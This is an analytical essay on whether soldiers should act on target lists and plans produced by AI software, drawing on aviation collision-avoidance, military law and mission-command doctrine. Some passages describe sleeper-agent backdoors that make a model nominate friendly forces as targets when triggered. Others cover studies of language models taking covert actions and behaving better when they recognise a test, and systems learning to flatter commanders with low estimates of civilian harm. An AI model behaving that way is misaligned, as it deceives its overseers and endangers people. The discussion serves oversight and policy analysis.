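The best case for obeying a machine because of its record comes from civil aviation. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet the system issues a traffic alert when that point is less than 48 seconds away and, at 35 seconds, a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The designers assumed that pilots would begin to respond within about five seconds, without first asking air traffic control.

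On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The one controller on duty in Zurich was handling two workstations about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

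Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know what TCAS had instructed, repeated his order to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. They switched off the autopilot about two seconds after its instruction and pushed the nose down, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigators. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

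The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, as each had been trained to do. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above those of TCAS, and DHL's manual did the opposite. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one plane would have climbed and the other descended. If both had waited for the controller, they would probably have survived too, because the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev was more than 1,100 feet below its original altitude when they collided.

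A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend just before its TCAS instructed it to climb. The pilots followed the controller while a DC-10 descended on its own TCAS instruction. The two crews avoided a collision only by last-second manoeuvres, which seriously injured nine people.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules, give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions. According to the aviation news service OPSGROUP, ICAO now requires pilots to follow an advisory unless doing so would put the aircraft in greater danger, such as from terrain or a stall.

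Pilots still often fail to obey TCAS advisories. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, studied radar recordings and concluded in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) that crews often fly advisories incorrectly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a study covering nine million flight hours, Drozdowski and Michalski found that pilots followed 38 per cent of advisories and either ignored or flew opposite to 58 per cent. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, gives 34 per cent for opposite manoeuvres alone. Some pilots were just slow to respond, since Drozdowski and Michalski found much better compliance 12 seconds after the advisory, but even then pilots were not flying almost a third of advisories correctly.

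Pilots describe their own behaviour more favourably. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, which *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises, respondents put the share of advisories not followed at 15 per cent. The main reason was that the crew could see the other aircraft. Seeing an aircraft gives the crew evidence independent of the machine, but according to FlightGlobal, the pilots' federation warns that it may not be the aircraft on the TCAS display.

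The radar figures are relevant to any system that relies on people to carry out its directions. A test that assumes prompt and correct responses measures how well the system would work with ideal pilots. The system provides less protection when pilots respond late or in the wrong direction, so a military that wants to rely on a record should test the software together with the people who will use it.

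### Why the TCAS rule works, and what war lacks

The main reason for obeying TCAS is that an unnecessary advisory usually does little harm. It typically moves an aircraft by 300 to 500 feet, though it can occasionally create a danger, which is why the rule has exceptions. Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb. Pilots should then obey if the chance that the advisory prevents a collision is above about 1 in 10,000, even though nearly every advisory may turn out to be unnecessary. A mistaken artillery strike, however, can kill a family, so a direction to fire may need to have at least a 90 per cent chance of being right before anyone obeys it.

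TCAS also solves a narrow problem using cooperative data. Every aircraft with a suitable transponder reports its altitude, and every pilot wants to avoid a collision. In war, the people a targeting system is used to find try to hide or to look like something else. A civilian driver would gladly identify himself but usually has no way to signal who he is.

Because the two aircraft's computers coordinate, each crew protects the other by following its advisory. A pilot who departs from the advisory, even for a reason that looks sensible, may fly into an aircraft whose crew did as instructed. Some military directions have this feature, such as instructions that keep friendly aircraft out of the path of friendly shells. A list of enemy targets mostly lacks it, because a gun crew that holds its fire to check a location may let a launcher escape but does not usually make another crew's correct action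 fatal.

A record for TCAS is also easier to build, because radar shows afterwards how close two aircraft came and what each crew did. American airliners had begun carrying it by 1990, and regulators in several countries evaluated it in service before engineers revised the software in 1993 to reduce nuisance alerts. Pilots obey TCAS without working through its reasons in the moment, but every pilot knows what an advisory is for, and the engineers who wrote the rules by hand know the reasons behind them. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for trusting a neural network whose reasoning nobody can trace.

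The argument from a proven record is strongest for directions that move people out of danger and are easy to reverse. One example is software that tracks incoming rockets and warns soldiers to take cover. Soldiers lose a few minutes if the warning is false, but obeying it may save their lives if it is correct. They should take cover at once, even if the software is often wrong.

### Enemies and updates

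A test record describes past performance, perhaps against an enemy who did not yet know about the system. Suppose half the vehicles in an area are hostile, and the detector flags 95 per cent of hostile vehicles and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A flag is then 95 per cent likely to be right. Now suppose the enemy learns how to make civilian trucks look like launchers, and the detector starts to flag 30 per cent of harmless vehicles. It still catches 95 per cent of real launchers, so users may notice nothing wrong, but *p*, the probability that a flag is right, has dropped to 0.76, and the army should no longer fire on a flag alone.

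Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe other forms of attack. An enemy can feed the system false sensor data or corrupt its training data. Someone can also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, and then, for example, nominates friendly forces as targets. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent. Research suggests that this behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which experts try to provoke it. Ordinary test cases will not reveal it, however many are run, if none contains the trigger.

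An army may run copies of one model at a hundred headquarters, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest at the same time. Enemies fool people too, as Yugoslav forces did in 1999 when they drew NATO air attacks onto dummy tanks, but a hundred analysts are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

The natural defence is to update the model, but the army then has to test it again. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector wrongly flags no more than 1 harmless object in 1,000, an army must test it on about 3,000 harmless objects without a single false flag. Testers have to draw those objects from the conditions of use. Some of the old record may carry over if the change was small, but even small changes can alter a neural network's behaviour in unexpected places. In Wood and Rebera's example, developers replace models within weeks or months, which leaves little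 time for this testing.

So an army that keeps updating its model relies on one with hardly any record, but if it leaves the model alone, the enemy makes the existing record obsolete. The army can reduce the problem by keeping the old version in service while it runs the new one alongside on live data, then switching only after people have scored the new version's outputs. This takes time, and in a fast-moving war the enemy may change tactics before the scoring is finished.

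### Models that recognise tests

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, pose a further difficulty. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly, for instance by withholding information relevant to a task. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

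The models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that idea, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement in these figures may therefore have depended on the models recognising the test, and might shrink in real use.

Anthropic found something similar later that month in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal activity corresponding to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo had looked at an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

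None of these experiments involved targeting, and a program that only labels vehicles in images is unlikely to have anything like a belief about being tested. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the Maven Smart System reportedly incorporates Claude. Where a language model summarises intelligence or ranks options, a good test result is weaker evidence than the same result from a simple classifier. Testers can use inputs that match real ones, for example by running the system on live intelligence feeds and scoring its outputs before anyone acts on them. This removes the obvious signs of a test, but testers can't easily be sure that it removes all of them.

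### Objectives that nobody scores

To build a record, someone must establish, case by case, whether the system was right. This is often possible for a label such as "tank", because soldiers may reach the vehicle or another sensor may get a better look. It is much harder for a direction such as "hold the crossroads until six". If the company holds the crossroads and the battle goes well, it might have gone just as well if the company had been elsewhere, and if the company suffers heavy losses, the alternative might have been worse. Commanders cannot rerun the battle to find out, and no two battles are similar enough for their results to be averaged.

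Even for targets, armies can easily measure the wrong thing. Damage assessment may confirm that a bomb destroyed the intended building, but not whether it was a weapons store. If nobody investigates, an army may count each approved nomination as a success, so the record measures how often people agree with the software. Missed targets are even harder to count, because nobody looks for what the software left out.

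Scoring can also teach a system the wrong behavior. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may learn to give commanders what they want, such as low estimates of civilian harm. If the score is based on users' approval, that system will build an excellent record. They also warn that if developers reward a system for decisions that fit existing doctrine, it may do badly against an enemy who fights in ways the doctrine does not cover.

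A proven record can therefore justify following a direction that identifies an object, if the conditions match those in which the system was tested and someone has checked its answers, but it can seldom justify following one that sets an objective. Simulated battles can be repeated many times, but they measure success against a simulated enemy, and the measure is only as good as the designers' definition of success.

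### What a record would tell the gun crew

On this view, the crew can act on the four locations without knowing why the software chose them, provided the crew knows how often entries of this kind have been right for this version of the software, with these sensors, in this terrain and against this enemy. The crew also needs someone to have set a threshold that reflects the harm of a mistake, since it cannot work one out from coordinates.

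An army could do most of this before the list reaches the guns. It could hold back every entry below the threshold and attach a short note to each of the others. For example, it could report that the software identified a rocket launcher in open country, that 96 per cent of such identifications were correct in recent scored use, and that the software has not changed since. The crew could then fire without seeing a picture, but it would need to notice when the note no longer fits, perhaps because the location is in a town or the enemy has begun to use decoys.

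The crew's list has no such note. Headquarters may be able to supply the figures by radio, and if they clear the threshold for the first two locations, the crew should fire at those two. The crew should treat an entry as a lead and get separate evidence before firing if that kind of target has no scored record or the conditions are outside those tested, even if the software is highly accurate elsewhere. If the list's ranking rests on a judgement about what would most help win the battle, the record is probably no evidence that the ranking is right, even when every target on the list is real.

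## The view that the chain of command decides

Gun crews have seldom seen the evidence for a target or known how often their information is right. They fire because someone with the authority to give the order has given it. People who think the chain of command decides see no reason to change this when software produces the list of targets. A machine has no rank, so nobody has a duty to obey it. If a commander orders the crew to act on the machine's output, the crew has a duty to obey the commander, and she is responsible for relying on the machine.

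A similar case is a sentry whose orders are to shut the gate when an alarm rings. He obeys the officer who gave the order, and the alarm is only his signal to act. If it rings for no reason, the officer who chose to depend on it has to explain why.

The law largely supports this view. Under American military law, an order is binding only if the person giving it has the authority to, and software can't hold a commission. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* and the ICRC both say that the rules on attacks bind people, not machines. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals".

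There is also a practical case for obedience. Headquarters may know that friendly infantry will cross a road in six minutes and that a machine gun at the second location covers the road. If each crew fires only when it finds the reasons convincing, the infantry cannot count on the shells. Even under mission command, subordinates usually choose only how to support the attack, not whether to support it.

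### What counts as an order

"A human ordered it" can describe different decisions. A general may order every unit in a region to use the software. A battery commander may order her crews to fire on whatever appears on their screens. An officer may study that morning's list of targets and order fire on the second entry. All three have given real orders, but only the officer has decided on a particular target.

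In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, finds the same ambiguity in the phrase "human in the loop". He gives the example of a car whose cruise control adjusts its speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but only supervises the loop if it covers just speed control. The phrase also sets no minimum for what the human must contribute. He argues that the Pentagon should instead judge targeting systems by meaningful human control, a standard he thinks it already applies in a disjointed way.

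For the crew, an order is evidence about a target only if the officer would probably have withheld it had the software's entry been wrong. Suppose 70 per cent of the entries are right. If an officer approves 95 per cent of the right entries and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, an entry she has approved is about 92 per cent likely to be right. If she has no time to look and approves 99 per cent of the right entries and 97 per cent of the wrong ones, an approved entry is still only about 70 per cent likely to be right. The crew hears the same order over the radio, with the same authority, in both cases.

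In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argued that soldiers can have a duty to obey even a mistaken order to fight, if the institution behind it is properly looking into whether the war is just. His argument applies fairly well to targeting. A crew has good reason to defer to a headquarters that examines whether its targets are lawful, but much less reason if the headquarters stopped doing so when it began using the software.

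### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It allows weapons that select and engage targets without a human approving each strike, although most kinds need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

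The directive gives duties to people at several levels. Those who authorise or direct a weapon's use, or who operate it, must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Testers must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. Designers must use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. A commander who follows the directive should therefore be able to base decisions on more than the weapon's output.

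Because the directive leaves out decision support, it covers software inside a weapon that points out possible targets to the operator, but not a separate program that does the same job for headquarters. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so a crew firing ordinary shells at locations from a decision-support program would be outside it for both reasons. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, are worded more broadly and hold personnel responsible for how they use AI, but they don't specify what an officer must check before she acts on a target list.

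*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap, but it would also put a program that only advises people in the same category as a missile.

### American policy in 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Public reporting up to early December mentions no new version, so the 2023 text was probably still in force, though the Pentagon may have replaced it without announcing it. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that clause concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and does not settle who is responsible for a mistaken strike.

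The order to revise the directive worried some members of Congress. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The U.S. House and Senate armed services committees both put rules on military AI into their drafts of the annual defence bill. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate draft would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses. Requiring that operators can supervise and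 stop a system is weaker than requiring a human to decide on each strike. The draft's only absolute rule is a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House draft is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it addresses the gun crew's problem more directly. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on force, including "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Weaponeering means choosing the munition for a target. Neither draft had become law by mid-November, and the bill's future was then uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

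A separate dispute concerned whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the AI company Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called current systems too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", designated the company a supply-chain risk, and by late October Anthropic had asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. A supplier is not part of the chain of command, but this dispute over its terms does not settle when a soldier should follow a machine's list.

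### The duty to obey and the duty to refuse

Military law presumes that orders are lawful. The American *Manual for Courts-Martial* lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. In wartime, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

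Soldiers must refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful. The best-known explanation of that standard comes from an Israeli military court, which in 1958 convicted border policemen of killing villagers at Kafr Qasim. The policemen had orders to shoot anyone who broke a curfew, and they killed nearly 50 people, many of whom were returning from work and didn't know the curfew had begun. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the unlawfulness of such an order should fly above it like a black flag. The policemen could see that they were shooting unarmed people, some of them children.

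Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies a similar test to defendants. Obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the defendant had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. At the Nuremberg trials, superior orders could reduce a sentence but could not excuse the crime. The United States, Israel and Russia have not joined the statute. American courts-martial apply a comparable rule, under which obeying orders is a defence unless the defendant knew they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

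A gunner who commits a war crime by following a direction from software, without any order from a superior, fails the first condition and cannot use this defence, because she had no duty to obey the software.

### When the reasons are hidden

The other two conditions are harder to apply when the reasons are hidden. An order to shoot prisoners is criminal on its face, but an order to fire at a set of coordinates sounds the same whether a rocket launcher or a clinic is there. The crew may therefore see no black flag, even if the strike is plainly unlawful to anyone with a picture of the site.

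Soldiers had this problem long before AI. In 1917, the German submarine commander Karl Neumann torpedoed the British hospital ship *Dover Castle* on orders from the German Admiralty, which had told its officers that the enemy was using hospital ships for military purposes. A German court acquitted him in 1921 because he had believed his orders were lawful. That year it also convicted two officers from another submarine, who had helped their commander fire on survivors in lifeboats after he sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*. The court held that everyone knew killing defenceless people in lifeboats was against the law.

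The gun crew's situation is closer to Neumann's. Its superiors claim that the targets are legitimate, and it cannot tell whether they are right. The law permits this partly on the assumption that someone higher up has checked. In 1948, an American tribunal trying German generals at Nuremberg held that a field commander may presume that his superiors properly determined an order's legality before issuing it, unless he has specific knowledge to the contrary.

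That presumption can be false with secret human orders too, but a court can at least question the person who had the reasons. If headquarters passes on the software's list unread, the crew wrongly presumes that someone reviewed it. A commander can avoid this by having someone examine each target before she orders fire, even if secrecy prevents her from telling the crew the findings.

The crew can still plot the coordinates on a map and compare them with the army's list of places it must not attack. If the third location is a marked hospital, the crew should hold its fire there and report the problem. Headquarters may have an answer, because hospitals can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for harmful acts, though normally only after a warning. An empty field on an old map proves little, because people may have put up tents there since.

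A crew that shells a clinic after honestly mistaking it for a launcher has usually committed no war crime, because it did not intend to attack a clinic. Firing is also the safer choice legally, since the crew will probably not be punished for obeying a bad order it could not recognise as bad, but may be court-martialled for refusing a good one. However, these legal risks give the crew no evidence about what is at the location.

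### Who answers for a mistaken strike

The claim that a commander's order settles who is responsible faces an objection from philosophers. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour well enough. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may both lack this control, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame.

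Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably. The officer who sent it did not choose the attack, and the more independent the aircraft is, the less its actions reflect her orders. The aircraft itself cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow thought fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

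The person who approves a strike recommended by a decision-support system may have had little control over it, even though that approval seems to avoid this gap. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took an indicator light to mean that a valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. An analyst who approves entries she cannot check could take the blame in the same way.

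Supporters of the chain of command reply to Matthias and Sparrow that the control a commander needs is over whether to use the system, where, for which targets and with what checks. She need not predict each output. An officer who sends badly trained troops into a crowded town answers for sending them, even though she can't predict each shot they fire. This is a good reply when the commander knew, or could have found out, how the system performs. It is weaker when her superiors required her to use it and withheld the test results, since she then has little more control than the analyst.

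Criminal law gives the reply only limited support. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But if a gunner makes an honest mistake in following the software, there is no crime for which she could be responsible under Article 28, because the gunner has not committed one and software cannot. Prosecutors could charge her for her own order, but they would generally have to prove that she meant to attack civilians or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. Evidence that she trusted a target list too much would usually not prove either.

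Similar gaps occur in wars without AI. In October 2015, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody for a war crime, because its investigators concluded that the attack on a hospital was unintentional. Armies can also remove commanders or try them for neglecting their duties, and a state can owe reparation for an unlawful strike. Someone in the chain of command can therefore often be made to answer for a mistake, although that person may never face a criminal court.

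Some scholars would name the person responsible beforehand. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that someone of high rank should accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. For decision support, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. They also want operators to review each target carefully at every stage, and the system to keep records that investigators can read.

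Naming someone makes clear whom to question but does not give that person control. A captain who must sign for 400 entries a day and cannot suspend the software would take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. The named person needs access to the test results and the power to demand further checks or stop using the system.

### When the procedures are wrong

Operators sometimes trust a machine too much because the army told them to. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that when people defer to decision-support software without thinking, the problem is mainly human error and seldom the software. They make an exception for standing procedures that require operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought.

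Suppose a headquarters instructs analysts to treat every entry scored above 80 as a confirmed target. When it writes the instruction, 95 per cent of those entries are correct. The fighting then moves into a city, where only 70 per cent are correct. An analyst who forwards 200 entries a week now forwards about 60 wrong ones. Disciplining her would leave the next analyst with the same instruction, so most of the fault lies with whoever set the threshold and whoever failed to measure the change.

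Kahn and colleagues' account of Lavender lends some support to this view. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. If so, an inquiry into wrongful strikes should start by asking who accepted those levels and on what evidence. Interviews with Israeli analysts suggest a more hurried process, so the account remains disputed.

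An army can correct a bad procedure only if someone monitors the results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets or support tactical decisions. Three of the 10 officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach staff those principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

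A faulty procedure does not excuse everyone who follows it. If the analyst watches the video and sees a water truck where the software has marked a launcher, she knows that this particular entry is wrong. She can no longer assume that her superiors have settled the matter, and she must report what she saw, even if the procedure requires her to forward the entry.

### The order the crew needs

On this view, the crew should first find out who, if anyone, ordered it to fire. If the target list came straight from the software and nobody with authority has ordered the crew to fire on those targets, the list is only information. The crew should report it and wait, which would not be disobedience.

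If an officer with authority has ordered fire on the four locations, the crew should fire without asking for the reasons, unless it can see that the order is unlawful or knows something the officer seems not to know. The crew should take a quick look at the map to check for such problems. If one location is a marked clinic, the crew should hold its fire there and report why, but still fire at the other three.

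A standing order to fire on whatever appears on the screen is a harder case for this view. The strictest version would treat it like any other order. But the crew's deference makes sense only if someone has looked into the targets, so a better version accepts such an order only if the commander has limited it to conditions in which she has good reason to trust the system. For example, she might allow immediate fire on launchers that a radar has just traced but require an officer's decision on everything else.

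The crew can leave much of the problem to the officer, but she cannot leave it to her superiors in the same way. If she is the first person to consider the list, none of them has examined the targets, and her rank gives her no information about what is at the four locations.

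## The view that trained judgement should decide

The officer who first considers the software's list may have no superior's decision to rely on, no explanation of the list and no record of how the software has performed in similar conditions. Supporters of trained judgement think no rule can settle in advance whether she should comply, because war keeps producing unforeseen cases. They would leave the decision to someone with the training and experience to make it who knows the purpose of the operation.

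In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg describes missile-defence systems that can fire by themselves once every subsystem reports "go". This is fast and works in the situations the designers planned for, but in other situations firing can be a mistake even when every subsystem reports "go". A person who follows a checklist can make the same mistake.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that evaluating opaque, probabilistic systems requires asking whether they fit their operational environment well enough to support sound judgement, and that reliability, transparency and past performance are not enough. For example, a classifier with an excellent record might fit badly if it sorts every truck into "hostile" or "harmless" in a war where a farmer carries ammunition one day and vegetables the next.

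### Mission command

Armies already have a doctrine, mission command, for situations that no one planned for. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. Its best-known early advocate, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, thought no plan could be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The U.S. Army's current version appears to be the one in *ADP 6-0* (2019).

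Under ADP 6-0, a commander's orders should especially emphasize the purpose of each task, and her statement of intent should be short enough for soldiers two levels below her to remember.

In one of the manual's examples, from the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman in 1864 to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the plan of campaign to him. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant had not explicitly asked for this in his letter, but Sherman could infer it because he knew how his campaign fitted into the overall plan. If Johnston had started sending troops away, Sherman would have known to stop him without waiting for a new order.

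Subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. They are then required to act on their own initiative. If there is time, they should first try to reach their commander. If they cannot reach her, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from the order. Before they do so, they should consider whether the new action would further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

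ADP 6-0 allows tighter control when several units have to coordinate closely, as in an air assault. A gun crew whose shells must land just before the infantry advances therefore has much less room for initiative than a patrol pursuing a retreating enemy.

Armies do not always practise mission command as they describe it. Before the 2019 edition, General Townsend, head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises NATO's definition for encouraging a top-down reading in which commanders delegate only the execution of a plan. Subordinates used to carrying out detailed plans from human headquarters will probably not start questioning plans from software.

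The Army's newest warfighting guide, *How the Army Fights*, came out in October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026) reports that the guide calls for AI to process sensor data and shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The guide also stresses that technology cannot replace soldiers' judgement, according to UA.News' *US Army issues new guide to modern warfare*. The Army can meet both aims if it saves time on processing data without cutting the time an officer has to think about the target.

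### A task without a purpose

In the earlier example, a planning program sends an infantry company to hold a crossroads until six in the morning, and the company's commander doesn't know why. She first has to decide how to hold it. She should keep the road clear if friendly trucks need to use it, but mine it if the purpose is to stop enemy tanks. The order fits both purposes, and if she mines a road that friendly trucks need, she could blow up her own army's convoy.

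She then has to give orders to her platoons. Under mission command, her intent should fit within the intent of the commander two levels above her. Since she doesn't know the purpose of the crossroads, she can only repeat the task, and her platoon leaders won't know its purpose either.

At three in the morning, enemy troops appear on another road four kilometres to the south. The company should move there if its purpose is to stop those troops, but stay if it is protecting an evacuation route. Its commander cannot tell whether moving would further the higher commander's intent or which other units depend on her staying. She can radio headquarters, but the call will not help if the staff know only that the program produced the task.

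Mission command is most useful when the radio fails, because subordinates who know the purpose of their orders can carry on without new ones. A company told only to stay in place until six has to either do that or guess what to do instead.

A human commander's statement of intent can fill part of this gap. ADP 6-0 distinguishes the purpose of a task from the broader purpose of the operation, and the intent supplies only the broader purpose. If a brigade commander writes that the enemy must not cross the river before morning, the company can see that its task is out of date once the enemy has crossed, but it still does not know how holding the crossroads was supposed to help.

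The brigade commander could read the program's plan and add a purpose for each task. This works if she decides that the crossroads is worth holding for the reason she gives, because the plan is then hers. If she is guessing at the program's reasons, adding a purpose can do more harm than giving none. Suppose she writes that the company is covering a withdrawal. The withdrawal ends at four, and the company leaves, as a well-trained unit should. But the program had also counted on the company to protect an artillery battery, which the enemy can now attack. If she had given no purpose, the company would have stayed until six.

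It is safer for the commander to set the purpose first and have the software propose tasks that serve it. She should then issue only tasks whose contribution to that purpose she or her staff can state. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) imagines roughly this arrangement in an infantry company in 2028, where the commander chooses the ground that matters, algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions. The article also calls for combat leaders to learn how such systems combine data into recommendations.

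A drawback of this method is that the commander will reject a plan that nobody on her staff can explain, even if it would have worked better than the one she chooses.

### What published guidance requires

Few official documents specifically address people who receive directions from software. The nearest American rules are ADP 6-0, which covers human orders, and Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons. Britain's main policy is a 2022 Ministry of Defence document on AI across defence. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. China has published little beyond papers for diplomats, such as its 2021 position paper on military AI.

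*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory, gives more detail on NATO. It builds on four years of work by a NATO research group but is not official policy.

| | What the operator must know | Who may override | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | For weapons, what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. For human orders, the purpose | Trained operators must be able to switch off a weapon's functions. Subordinates must depart from orders that no longer serve the intent | Training on each weapon system, which the services review periodically, and practice in using initiative |
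| United Kingdom | Enough about the system for the person's role, which may include how it fails | People must be able to exercise judgement over outcomes, with a level of control that depends on the context | Staff must be trained and competent to use or understand the system |
| NATO | In the research group's work, the situation, the system's reasons and how it is likely to behave | Under the 2021 principles, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | In Boardman and McNeish's paper, training for everyone involved in a system's deployment and use |
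| China | No detailed public standard | Weapons must stay under human control, and people must be able to halt them at any time | "Necessary" training for operators, with no public detail |

All of these documents deal with what people should know about the machine or how they can stop it, but only ADP 6-0 requires that subordinates know the purpose of their tasks. This requirement was written for orders from human commanders. An officer who turns a program's output into an order has to meet this requirement, but the program's developers do not.

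The right to switch a system off is also less useful for decision support than for weapons. Halting a missile prevents an explosion, but switching off a targeting program does not recall the list it has already sent to gun crews. The crews need permission to disregard an entry on that list, and none of these documents clearly gives it.

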